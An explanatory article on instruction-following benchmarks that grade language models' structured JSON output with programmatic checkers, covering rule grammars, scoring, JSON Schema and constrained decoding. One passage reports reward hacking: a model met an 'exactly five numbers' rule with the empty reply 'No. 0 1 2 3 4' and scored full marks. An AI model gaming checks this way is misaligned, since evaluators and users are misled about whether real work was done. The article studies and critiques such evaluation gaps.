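# Benchmarks that test language models with checkable rules on structured output

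## What a checkable rule is and what the benchmarks measure

Instruction-following benchmarks measure how well a large language model carries out the instructions in a prompt. Some use only rules that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. The model receives a task with one or more rules, and the program checks its response. The score is the share of rules the model follows, or the share of prompts where it follows every rule. Researchers developed this method for free text, such as essays, poems and emails, and now also apply it to structured output, which has a fixed machine-readable format that other software can use directly.

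A request of this kind might read:

> Write one quiz question on photosynthesis as JSON with a stem, options and an answer. Give exactly four options. Do not use the word "light". Begin the stem with "Which of the following".

JSON is a plain-text format in which named fields hold values. In a multiple-choice question, the stem is the question text and the options are the possible answers. The correct option is called the key, and the wrong ones are called distractors. The task here is to write the question, and the three sentences after that instruction are constraints, or rules, that the output must also meet. A checker is a deterministic program that reads an output and returns pass or fail for one rule. Here, one checker would count the entries under "options", another would search for the word "light", and a third would compare the opening of the stem with the required phrase.

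This output passes all of them:

```json
{
  "stem": "Which of the following gases does photosynthesis consume?",
  "options": ["Carbon dioxide", "Oxygen", "Nitrogen", "Helium"],
  "answer": "Carbon dioxide"
}
```

This one fails a single rule, because "light" appears in the stem:

```json
{
  "stem": "Which of the following pigments absorbs light in a leaf?",
  "options": ["Chlorophyll", "Haemoglobin", "Melanin", "Bilirubin"],
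  "answer": "Chlorophyll"
}
```

A biology teacher might still prefer the second question. A program can check whether an output is well formed and whether it follows the rules, but not whether it is any good. A parser, the program that reads JSON, rejects malformed output, such as an object with a missing bracket. The checkers then test the parsed output against the rules. Neither step checks the biology, so if the answer in the first output were changed to "Oxygen", which is false, the output would still parse and pass every checker.

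The gap between valid and correct output is easiest to measure when there is a reference answer. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON Schema, which is a standard way to specify the fields, types and sizes that a JSON object may have. On the combined leaderboard, GPT-5.4 produced valid, schema-conforming JSON 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference, and every value matched in only 46.9% of its objects. The matching is strict ("United States" scores zero where the reference has "American"), so the true error rate must be lower than these figures suggest. Still, a schema check alone would have missed almost all of the errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tracks such errors with a separate rate for outputs that fit the schema but fail on content, and *LLMStructBench* (2026) reports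 that different prompting strategies shift errors between the structure and the values.

The task of writing a quiz question has no reference answer of that sort. Thousands of different questions on photosynthesis would be acceptable, and no program can compare an output with all of them, so a person or another model has to judge the question's quality.

### Why a program does the grading

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the case for checkers in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the benchmark IFEval. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a second panel may reach different verdicts from the first. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, costs less, but it may be biased and its abilities limit its accuracy. Both have more trouble with vague instructions, such as writing in "a funny tone", because nobody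 can say exactly when a text follows them. A checker costs almost nothing to run, and anyone who has the code will get the same verdict on the same output.

Later work has mostly confirmed the worry about LLM judges, at least for rules that involve counting. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, assembled 820 pieces of writing with known verdicts, of which 429 broke at least one rule. GPT-4.1, prompted to judge them directly with two worked examples, passed 347 of those 429 and wrongly failed only two of the compliant pieces. It tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. Su and colleagues then had the model split each instruction into single rules and write code to check the countable ones, so that it judged only tone and topic itself. The number of wrong passes fell to 23.

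GPT-4.1 is an old model, and other judges can do better. With the same plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right verdict on 79.6% of the items, against 57.4% for GPT-4.1. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even in frontier models when they checked fine-grained criteria. Those models were judging long research and coding work, which is much harder to grade than a word count.

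In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) ran LLM judges repeatedly on the same outputs from two workplace applications and got the same verdict more than 99% of the time. But on word-counting rules, the stated reasons agreed in as few as 19% of runs, because the judge gave a different count from one run to the next. Consistent verdicts on such rules are therefore weak evidence that the judge counted the words. The verdicts may also change over time because providers update hosted models, sometimes without notice, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out. The same paper weakens one part of the original case, because it found only a very small bias towards longer answers in every judge it tested, though it used just one prompt template and one way of measuring the bias.

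Checkers can test only a limited range of qualities. No short program can tell whether a reply shows empathy, for example. Shergadwala therefore advises auditors to use code for everything it can decide and to keep LLM judges for questions of meaning. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in multi-turn conversations, returned to using only LLM judges after testing four candidates on answers with known verdicts. The limitation may be modest for software developers. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, cite an earlier study of developers' prompts in which over 80% of the output constraints were objectively verifiable.

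Checkers also give up any view of whether the task got done, and this seems to me the more serious loss.

Pyatkin, Malik and Graf built IFBench, the main successor to IFEval, from 58 new kinds of rule (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). Yoon, Seo and colleagues ran frontier models on it (*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2026). One prompt required exactly five numbers in the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full marks. Three LLM judges gave that reply an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the rule. Models with the highest rule scores tended to have the largest drops in quality.

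The evidence for what checkers miss comes from quality ratings by LLM judges, which the checkers were meant to replace. The DeepSeek case doesn't require a judge, since any reader can see that the reply is empty. Missing such failures matters in practice because, as Yoon and colleagues note, the evaluation platform Artificial Analysis rates instruction following by IFBench's rule score alone.

### How IFEval set the pattern

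Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, released IFEval in November 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of rule, and the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) credits it with popularizing automatically verifiable instructions. Zhou and colleagues chose rules they thought were either easy to verify or common in real applications. Because a rule had to meet only one of these criteria, the benchmark includes some that few users would ever need, such as using a given letter at least a certain number of times.

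To write the prompts, they began with base prompts, such as a request for an essay, and appended one to three randomly selected rules to each. These rules can conflict, for example by requiring five paragraphs in fewer than twenty words, so they used a language model, prompted with a few examples, to identify illogical prompts, and removed those. They used the same technique to rephrase the remaining prompts. Without rephrasing, a high score might only mean that a model handles one wording well. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

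*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists a small number of flawed items that remained after the editing, including a prompt that requires exactly six asterisks but shows seven.

Each finished item has four parts: an identifying number, the prompt, a list of rule types, and the parameters for each rule. *IndicIFEval* (2026) describes this format and reuses it for Indian languages. For the photosynthesis request, the list would contain the forbidden-words type with "light" as its parameter. The same checker can then handle any forbidden word, and a new prompt needs no new code.

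Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) report in *M-IFEval* that 305 of IFEval's 541 prompts carry one rule, 179 carry two and 57 carry three, for a total of 834 rules. About a fifth of these rules belong to the types closest to structured output and quiz questions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) draws one, two or three rules per prompt at the same rates as IFEval and scores the results with the official IFEval code.

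| IFEval rule type | What the output must do | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | Avoid every word on a list | 49 |
| Include keywords | Contain every word on a list | 39 |
| Number of bullets | Have exactly N bullet points | 31 |
| End phrase | Finish with a given phrase and nothing after it | 26 |
| JSON format | Be JSON from start to finish | 17 |
| Choose from options | Answer with one of the given phrases | 10 |

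One IFEval prompt closely resembles the photosynthesis request. The model receives the statement that the French Revolution began because the king tried to tax the people, and must write a question about it in JSON without using the words "revolution" or "tax".

The JSON rule in IFEval, however, does not mention fields, so it cannot require exactly four options or a stem that begins with a given phrase. Rules that apply to the whole output can also conflict with the format. A JSON object ends with a closing brace, so it cannot end with a set phrase unless the phrase rule applies to one field inside the object.

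Mao and Chen built their 600 prompts around rules that each apply to a single field. In their running example, the model must return a news brief as a JSON object with a headline and a list of bullets. The headline must contain "report" and "policy" and be at most 60 characters long, and the list must have three items of at most 15 words each. The checker parses the object, extracts the field a rule applies to and runs a one-line Python test on that field alone. If the object does not parse, every rule on its fields fails. The photosynthesis request needs the same kind of check, with a length test on "options" and a prefix test on "stem".

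### Counting rules and counting prompts

IFEval reports two figures, and most later benchmarks of this kind have kept at least one of them. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of single rules that the outputs follow. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the output follows every rule. If prompt *i* of *N* carries *kᵢ* rules and the output passes *pᵢ* of them, then

$$\text{instruction-level} = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i k_i}, \qquad \text{prompt-level} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } p_i = k_i}{N}.$$

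Suppose a model answers three quiz requests, on photosynthesis, volcanoes and the French Revolution, with three rules each. It follows all three rules on photosynthesis and misses one on each of the other topics. Seven of nine rules pass, so instruction-level accuracy is 78%. Only one of three prompts passes in full, so prompt-level accuracy is 33%. Had both misses fallen in the same output, the instruction-level figure would still be 78%, but the prompt-level figure would be 67%. (IFEval gives each figure in a strict and a loose version, depending on whether the checker sees only the raw output or also lightly cleaned copies of it.)

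The prompt-level figure is the relevant one for software that discards any output with a fault. The instruction-level figure is more useful for finding which rules a model has trouble with. On IFHierBench, GPT-5.5 followed 65.3% of the rules and got 53.7% of the prompts entirely right.

Prompt-level accuracy is usually lower than instruction-level accuracy, and it has to be when every prompt has the same number of rules. When the number of rules varies, prompt-level accuracy can be higher. Gemini 3 Flash got 33.2% of IFHierBench's prompts right but only 24.1% of its rules. Mao and Chen attribute this to broken outer structures, which cause everything nested inside them to fail. Weighting also contributes. At each nesting depth, the model's instruction-level accuracy is higher than its prompt-level accuracy, and the overall order reverses only because the deeply nested prompts, where the model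 did worst, contain more of the rules.

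## Writing a rule that a program can decide

Accuracy figures like these combine the results of many checkers, and a checker can test a rule only if the rule leaves nothing to interpretation. Even for a seemingly clear rule like "Give exactly four options", somebody has to specify where in the output the options are, what counts as one option, and how the count should compare with four before a program can test it.

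Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) spell out such details in *LexInstructEval*, a benchmark of rules about the wording and layout of free text. They write each rule as a triplet of Procedure (where to look), Relation (how to compare) and Value (what to compare with). The same grammar works for JSON with small changes.

### The triplet grammar

One sample instruction in the project's documentation is "The second sentence of the final paragraph must contain the word 'future'." Its Procedure is a path to the last paragraph and then to the second sentence in it. The Relation is `contain`, and the Value is "future".

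Each step on the path combines a level of text with a selector. The levels range from the whole answer down through paragraphs, lines, bullet points, sentences and words to punctuation marks and single letters (for Chinese, single characters). Another level, the pattern, covers any string that matches a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text such as "a capital letter followed by a full stop".

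Ren and colleagues define the levels mechanically. A paragraph, for example, is a block of text separated from the next by at least two newline characters. If an essay has only single newlines between its paragraphs, the checker treats it as one paragraph.

The selectors determine which part of a level the rule is about:

| Selector | Symbol | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| N-th element | `@N` | One element, with `@-1` for the last; `@` alone returns every element |
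| Before | `!N` | All the text before the N-th element |
| After | `$N` | All the text after the N-th element |
| Between | `%` | The text between elements |
| Count | `#` | The number of elements or occurrences |

*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already built rules out of levels, counts and positions. In its grammar, a required word is one whose count must be above zero, and a banned word is one whose count must be zero.

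LexInstructEval adds a typing rule that limits numerical relations such as `=` and `>` to counts, and text relations such as `contain` and `startswith` to text. A rule writer therefore can't require the second sentence to be "greater than 5" and has to specify what to count, such as the words in that sentence. Other restrictions prevent the same rule from being written in two ways. For example, `startswith` works only with the `@` selector, because requiring the text before sentence 5 to start with a phrase is the same as requiring sentence 1 to start with it.

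The type assigned to a rule can also change the verdict. *DIALEVAL* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to include the value 42. The response "approximately 42" passes if the instruction is classed as a content rule, which accepts an equivalent meaning, but fails if it is classed as a numerical rule, which requires the exact figure.

The Value in a triplet is a fixed number or string, so the grammar cannot directly require a quiz question's "answer" field to repeat one of its options, which differ from one output to the next. The later scheme in *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) can handle such cases. It divides a rule into Scope, Target and Range, and the Range may depend on another measurement of the same output, as in a rule that each sentence must be longer than the one before.

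### From output to verdict

LexInstructEval's engine checks a triplet in three steps. It first isolates a passage by following the Procedure, which narrows the whole response to a smaller piece of text at each step. Next it identifies the target, which is a number if the Procedure ends in a count and otherwise the passage itself. Finally, it compares the target with the Value.

For the sample instruction, the engine would keep the last paragraph, split it into sentences and keep the second. There is nothing to count, so that sentence is the target, and the engine searches it for "future". If the word appears only in the first sentence, the rule fails. (On a sample of 500 cases, the engine agreed with human experts 97% of the time.)

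A Procedure may select several elements, such as every paragraph, and the rule then passes only if every element passes. This makes rules about every option stricter than they look. If a model keeps each of four options under a word limit 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four will comply in only about 66% of its outputs (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

If the "options" list is empty, no option breaks the word limit, so a checker that uses Python's `all()` function will return a pass. A separate rule on the number of options catches the empty list.

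A checker needs to isolate the passage a rule applies to, because searching the whole response can pass an output that breaks the rule. Mao and Chen describe a financial report whose "Highlights" subsection must mention "YoY" (year over year). A checker that searched the full text would pass any report containing "YoY", even if the model had never written that subsection.

Checkers have trouble with this first step when the response is free text. Wen and colleagues use the example of ten titles with eight words each. A model might number the titles, put them in bold or give each its own line, and a checker written for one of these formats will misread the others. They have a judge model write the code that finds the titles in each response. This handles more formats, but the verdict then depends on a model again. JSON largely avoids the problem because field names and list boundaries mark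 where each part begins and ends.

### How models did on LexInstructEval

Ren and colleagues created the triplets before the sentences. A program generated the triplets and filtered out conflicting rules, and templates turned the rest into natural language. A language model then screened the wording, and human annotators reviewed every instruction to make sure it stated all its requirements. Working in this order helps the annotators because the checker's logic is already fixed, so they can compare each sentence against it.

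The benchmark has 2,475 instructions, 1,243 in English and 1,232 in Chinese. A scoring formula sorts them into Easy (653), Medium (744) and Hard (1,078). Deeper paths, harder selectors, stricter relations and more complex values raise the score, and a multiplier raises it further when an instruction has several rules.

Ren and colleagues tested 31 models, all from 2025 or earlier. For seven of them, the table gives the percentage of responses that passed without any cleaning.

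| Model | Chinese | English | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.9 | 63.5 | 70.2 |
| o4-mini | 73.5 | 61.1 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0 | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 44.0 | 33.4 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 40.4 | 33.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1 | 23.4 | 22.7 |

On Hard instructions, o3 fell to 49.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 32.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4 scored below 20%. Every model did worse as the difficulty grade rose, and Ren and colleagues take this as support for their grading. But part of the decline comes from the scoring, because an instruction with more rules gives a model more ways to fail.

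They also attribute the gap between Chinese and English to the models. But the two sets are not translations of each other, and their smallest units differ (letters in English, whole characters in Chinese), so the English set may simply be harder.

Their most useful finding for structured output is that, for both o3 and DeepSeek-R1, adding a level to a rule's path usually reduced accuracy more than adding another shallow rule. Mao and Chen's results suggest that newer models still have trouble with deeper rules. GPT-5.5 got 86.7% of their prompts entirely right when every rule applied to the response as a whole, 49.3% when the rules went one level down, and 35.3% at three levels.

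Its accuracy on single rules dropped from 95.2% to 59.8% at the first level of nesting but did not fall further, and was 66.9% at three levels. The continued decline on whole prompts therefore probably comes from the number of rules in them. Some of the first drop is due to the scoring, since a missing section fails every rule inside it.

### The photosynthesis request as triplets

To use the grammar on JSON, the levels of text have to give way to fields. A standard notation for this already exists: Gössner, Normington and Bormann (2024), in *JSONPath*, define a syntax for selecting values inside a JSON document. In a shortened form of it, `stem` is the text of the stem and `options[*]` is every item in the list of options. The three rules then become:

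| Rule in the request | Procedure | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give exactly four options | `options[*]`, count | `=` | 4 |
| Do not use the word "light" | `stem`, `options[*]` and `answer`, text of each | `notcontain` | "light" |
| Begin the stem with "Which of the following" | `stem`, text | `startswith` | "Which of the following" |

The request for JSON with a stem, options and an answer is a precondition for all three.

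The typing rule also holds here, because the first row compares a count with a number and the other two compare text with text. But JSON values also have types, and a checker that doesn't test for them can confuse them. In Python, `len()` returns the number of items in a list but also the number of characters in a string. An output with `"options": "ABCD"` would pass a test of length alone, so the checker must first confirm that "options" is a list.

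### What the English left open

Writing the table required several decisions that the request does not settle. Consider this output:

```json
{
  "stem": "Which of the following does a leaf absorb to power photosynthesis?",
  "options": ["A. Light", "B. Sound", "C. Magnetism", ""],
  "answer": "Light"
}
```

A simple checker would pass the output on all three rules, because the list has four items, the lower-case string "light" appears nowhere, and the stem opens correctly. A second programmer, working from the same request, might write a checker that ignores case when searching for "light" and leaves empty strings out of the count. That checker would fail the output on two of the three rules.

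The word ban is the hardest to settle, because its scope depends on what the teacher wants. A teacher worried that the stem will give the answer away would ban "light" only in the stem, and "Light" would be a good answer. If the teacher wants a question about some other part of photosynthesis, the ban should cover the options and the answer too. The triplets above use the second reading.

The empty string is easier. Hardly anyone would call it an option, but `len()` counts it unless the programmer excludes it.

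Labels such as "A." don't change the number of options as long as they stay inside the strings, but they can affect other rules. Many checkers count any string between spaces as a word, so "A. Carbon dioxide" has three words and would break a limit of two. The label also prevents an exact match between the option "A. Light" and the answer "Light". A model might also use the letters as field names, with "A" holding the first option and "B" the second, in which case the output would have four options but no list.

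Existing benchmarks resolve similar questions differently. An output with a fourth field, such as an explanation, still passes Mao and Chen's test for required fields, which checks only that the listed fields are present. It would fail the JSON test in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which accepts only the exact set of fields requested. List numbering also needs a convention. Mao and Chen's inventory counts positions from zero, but their prompts call the first element "item 1", so the code has to convert between the two or it will test the wrong item.

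Each of these choices is acceptable in itself, but a score becomes misleading when the checker depends on a choice that can't be inferred from the prompt, because a failure may then reflect a different reading of the request. Benchmark writers can avoid this by stating in the prompt everything the checker assumes.

Programming benchmarks show how often tests fail to match their instructions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) uses the term "instruction–verifier mismatch" for a test that checks behaviour the instruction never specified or rejects a solution the instruction permits. It cites OpenAI's 2024 review of SWE-bench, which grades solutions to real software problems by running tests. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Mismatches in rules for quiz questions have the same cause but should be less common,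 because those rules are far simpler.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) states its counting rules in the prompts. The word-count prompts define a word as any whitespace-separated token and add that "state-of-the-art" counts as one. The line-count prompt asks for "non-empty lines". Zhan and colleagues use the same definition of a word, and their checker also counts headings and any introductory text, but their basic prompt reads only "Answer using exactly N words."

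With the assumptions written in, the photosynthesis request might read:

> Write one quiz question on photosynthesis. Return only a JSON object with the fields "stem" (a string), "options" (a list of strings) and "answer" (a string). Give exactly four non-empty options. You may add labels such as "A." Do not use "light" as a separate word, in upper or lower case, in any of these fields. Begin the stem with "Which of the following".

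The core of the checker is then short:

```python
q = json.loads(output)
texts = [q["stem"], *q["options"], q["answer"]]

# Exactly four options, none of them empty
isinstance(q["options"], list) and len(q["options"]) == 4 \
    and all(o.strip() for o in q["options"])

# No "light" as a separate word, in upper or lower case
not any(re.search(r"\blight\b", t, re.IGNORECASE) for t in texts)

# Fixed opening
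q["stem"].startswith("Which of the following")
```

The precise version of the request is twice as long, and few teachers would write it that way. The wording of a precise rule also affects how often models follow it. Zhan and colleagues gave nine models the same word-count rule in several forms and checked every answer with the same code. The models complied 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", but 36.7% when the number came at the end of a longer sentence.

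### Choosing the number in "exactly N"

In the rule "exactly four options", the number four is a parameter. Yao and colleagues call a rule with an unspecified value, such as "a sentence with exactly *x* words", a constraint structure. They call it a constraint once *x* has a value. The benchmark draws a value for each prompt from a range its designers must choose in advance.

Some values make a rule impossible or absurd. Yao and colleagues point out that no grammatical two-word sentence begins with "The", and that a 1,928-word sentence is possible but would hardly ever occur in normal writing. They avoid both problems by taking values from existing text. Given a range of 5 to 10 words, their program searches Wikipedia, news articles and books for sentences of that length. They then write prompts using the lengths it found, so each constraint has at least one natural solution.

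Mao and Chen instead calculate which numbers a rule can use. Their news brief allows 60 characters in the headline and requires two words that take up 13, including the space between them, so any further rule about the headline's length has to use a number from 13 to 60. They also keep the average word between three and eight characters long, which rules out combinations such as ten words in twenty characters.

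A rule's parameters also affect its difficulty. Vasileva wanted to measure how accuracy changes as a prompt goes from one rule to twelve, and harder values in the longer prompts would have confounded the result. The parameter ranges are therefore the same for every prompt length. Word-count targets, for example, are always between 40 and 60.

Vasileva chose these ranges by trying each rule alone on three models of varying ability and adjusting the values until the pass rate was between 20% and 80%. Rules that stayed below 5% or above 95% did not help compare the models. One rule dropped for this reason required words to alternate between short and long. No model passed it, even after three attempts to relax it, because English text contains far more short words than long ones.

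This tuning makes it easier to tell models apart, but it also makes the average score depend partly on the target the designer chose. A 50% pass rate on such a benchmark does not imply that models ignore half of the rules in everyday requests.

A rule that sets the number of answer options in a quiz question is a poor test if it always requires four. Many multiple-choice questions have four options anyway, so a model could overlook the rule and still pass. Varying the required number between three and six would catch this while keeping the request reasonable. A question with one option offers no choice, and one with twenty would force the model to invent wrong answers that no student would consider. The range has to stay fixed once testing begins, or the designers could change a model's score by choosing different numbers. A drawback of publishing the range is that developers can then train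 on exactly those values.

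## Rules placed in the output schema

The checkers in the last section read finished outputs, but with JSON, software can also enforce some rules while the model is writing. A developer can put these rules in a JSON Schema and send it with the prompt, and the provider's software blocks any output that would break them. Outputs almost always follow rules enforced this way, so checking those rules no longer shows whether the model would have followed them unaided.

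### What a schema can state

For the photosynthesis request, the schema might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "stem": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^Which of the following",
      "description": "The question text. Do not use the word 'light'."
    },
    "options": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": { "type": "string", "pattern": "\\S" },
      "minItems": 4,
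      "maxItems": 4,
      "description": "The choices. Do not use the word 'light'."
    },
    "answer": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "The correct option, copied exactly. Do not use the word 'light'."
    }
  },
  "required": ["stem", "options", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keywords `minItems` and `maxItems` fix the number of options at four. Each `pattern` is a regular expression that the string must match. The stem's pattern requires the fixed opening, and `\\S` rules out empty options by requiring at least one character that isn't a space. The last two lines require all three fields and forbid any others.

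A validator, the program that compares a JSON document with a schema, tests all of these keywords but ignores `description`, so an output with "light" in the stem would be valid. The model receives the descriptions, so the ban still works as an instruction, but nothing enforces it.

| Rule | Where it can go |
|---|---|
| Exactly four options | `minItems` and `maxItems` |
| Every field present | `required` |
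| Difficulty is "easy", "medium" or "hard" | `enum`, a list of allowed values |
| Stem opens with a set phrase | `pattern` |
| Stem has at most 120 characters | `maxLength` |
| Stem has at most 15 words | No keyword of its own, but a clumsy `pattern` can do it |
| No field contains "light" | `not` combined with `pattern` |
| The answer repeats one of the options | `description` only |
| The wrong options are plausible | `description` only |

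JSON Schema cannot express the rule about the answer because it has no keyword that compares the contents of two fields. A developer can avoid the problem by asking for a letter and listing "A" to "D" under `enum`. Every valid answer then refers to one of the four options, though it may still be wrong.

The word ban differs because the standard can express it but the software often can't enforce it. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 schemas from real software and counted the keywords in them. Nearly three quarters used `required`, and about one in nine limited the size of an array. The keyword `not` appeared in 670 schemas, and none of the six enforcement tools it examined supported that keyword.

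### Constrained decoding

The usual way to enforce a schema is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called an engine runs alongside the model and repeats these steps for every token:

1. The engine works out where the output stands in the schema, for example "inside the options list, after the third item".
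2. It builds a mask, which marks each token in the model's vocabulary as allowed or forbidden at that point.
3. The model calculates a probability for every token, as it would without the engine.
4. The engine removes the forbidden tokens, and the next token comes from those that remain.
5. The output grows by that token. The token that ends the output stays forbidden until the JSON object is complete.

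If the model gives token *t* the probability *p(t)*, and the mask *m(t)* is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for the others, then the new probability is

$$p'(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u)}.$$

Suppose the schema requires exactly four options and the model has just written the fourth. The model gives a probability of 70% to a comma, which would start a fifth option, 20% to the closing bracket, and 10% to tokens that would be invalid there anyway. The engine removes the comma and the other invalid tokens, so the bracket's probability rises to 100%. After the third option, the engine removes the bracket instead, because the list would be too short.

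A model that can't count would therefore produce four options every time. If a benchmark enforced the rule and then scored it, every model would get close to 100%, and the score would measure the engine. Enforcing the rule also doesn't control what goes into the list. A model that would have stopped at three options has to write a fourth, which may be a filler such as "None". OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide similarly warns that when the input is unrelated to the schema, the model still tries to fill in the fields and may invent their contents.

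Benchmark designers who want to test the model can turn enforcement off, or enforce only the basic structure and score the output against the remaining rules. Either way, they need to report the setting, because a rule may not test the model when it is enforced.

### How well the engines work

Geng and colleagues measured the efficiency, coverage and quality of four open-source engines (Guidance, Llamacpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the built-in schema enforcement of OpenAI and Gemini. Their benchmark has 9,558 schemas in ten sets, ranging from short function signatures to configuration files with thousands of fields.

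The engines varied widely in speed. On the function signatures, a typical output took 1.08 seconds without an engine, 0.50 seconds with Guidance and 4.84 seconds with Outlines. Outlines spent 3.48 of those seconds translating the schema before generating anything. Guidance can be faster than using no engine because it skips ahead when the schema allows only one continuation. For example, the model doesn't have to generate the field name "options" if nothing else could come next.

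Newer work has found much larger slowdowns. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but added no delay on a harder maths set.

To measure coverage, Geng and colleagues first recorded whether an engine accepted each schema, then generated one output per schema and validated it. The table shows the percentage of all schemas in each set that passed each step, for the function signatures and for large GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

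| Engine | Signatures: accepted | Signatures: valid output | Large: accepted | Large: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| Llamacpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | 86 | under 1 | – |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the large schemas but produced valid output for every schema it accepted. The open-source engines accepted far more and failed more often. Outlines mostly exceeded the time limits set by Geng and colleagues, which were 40 seconds to prepare a schema and another 40 to generate the output.

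The rows aren't fully comparable because the open-source engines ran with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, while the two companies used their own models. The engine versions date from late 2024, and the benchmark is hosted by the project that makes Guidance, the engine that did best overall. All the engines did well on function signatures, and a quiz schema is about as simple.

A valid output also doesn't prove that the engine enforced the schema, because the model may have complied on its own. To tell these cases apart, Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs schemas with documents marked valid or invalid. They fed each document through the engine token by token and recorded whether it blocked any token.

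An engine is under-constrained if it lets an invalid document through, and over-constrained if it blocks a valid one. XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 of the suite's 43 categories, and over-constrained in 5. Llamacpp was under-constrained in 7 categories and over-constrained in 18. Guidance was under-constrained in the fewest categories, just one, and over-constrained in 7.

Under-constrained engines are easier for a benchmark to detect, because an ordinary checker run on the finished output will find whatever got through. Over-constrained engines are harder to detect because every output is valid and the answers the engine blocked never appear. *BenchCLAMP* (2022) gives an early example from work on translating sentences into formal queries. Its grammars came from the training data and lacked some combinations that the test data needed, and in some settings models did worse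 with the grammar than without it.

### Which keywords the providers enforce

Since those tests, OpenAI has added keywords for array sizes and patterns to the list it enforces. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide describes a narrower set for Claude.

| Keyword | OpenAI (August 2026) | Anthropic (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| `minItems` | Yes | Only the values 0 and 1 |
| `maxItems` | Yes | No |
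| `enum` | Yes | Yes, except for capitalization |
| `pattern` | Yes | Simple patterns only |
| `format`, such as dates and email addresses | Yes | Yes |
| `minLength` and `maxLength` | Unclear | No |

The last row is unclear for OpenAI because the guide omits both keywords from its list of supported string properties, but also lists them as features that fine-tuned models "additionally" lack. That wording would make little sense if ordinary models lacked them too.

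OpenAI can therefore enforce "exactly four options", but Anthropic can't. The schema above would cause an error if sent unchanged to Claude's API. Most of Anthropic's software helpers avoid this by removing the unsupported keywords and adding them to the field's description as text. Many then validate the response against the original schema. Anthropic's Ruby example includes such a rule, asking for three to five famous numbers. The API can enforce neither limit, so Claude has to follow the rule by itself.

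Anthropic's schema patterns also don't support word boundaries or lookahead, which are the usual ways to ban a word in a regular expression. On Claude, the ban on "light" therefore has to stay in the description.

It is harder to establish which schema keywords Gemini supports. Google's *Structured outputs* guide uses `enum` in its examples, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* adds limits on numbers, among other keywords. The *response schema* reference for LangChain, a popular software library, lists `minItems` and `maxItems` among the features that Google's development kit converts for Gemini. But according to dottxt, a company that sells its own structured-output service, Gemini silently ignored unsupported keywords as of February 2026. A developer could then easily believe that a rule was in force when it wasn't.

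These differences can distort a comparison between models. If a benchmark sends the same quiz schema to each provider through that provider's official helper, OpenAI enforces the number of options, but Claude has to follow it without enforcement, so Claude could score lower even if it is better at counting. A benchmark can avoid this by replacing the list with four required fields, "option_a" to "option_d", which both providers can enforce, or by specifying the number only in the prompt.

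Both providers note that the output may still not match an enforced schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit. Claude may also return an `enum` value capitalized differently than in the schema, so a checker that requires an exact match will reject some answers that a person would accept.

Working software also limits the number of options. Claude's AskUserQuestion tool lets an agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) ask the user for a decision. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, each call contains one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options and a label of at most 12 characters. Spring AI Community's *AskUserQuestionTool*, a version for another framework, keeps the limit of two to four options but allows up to ten questions.

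Anthropic's schema enforcement doesn't cover the maximum number of options or the length of the label, so Claude must follow these limits itself or the software must validate the call afterwards. This makes "two to four options" a realistic rule to test. The count again depends on whether the checker reads the model's call or the choices shown to the user. The same documentation suggests that applications add an "Other" choice for free text, so a user may see five choices when the model wrote four.

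### Rules hidden in parameter descriptions

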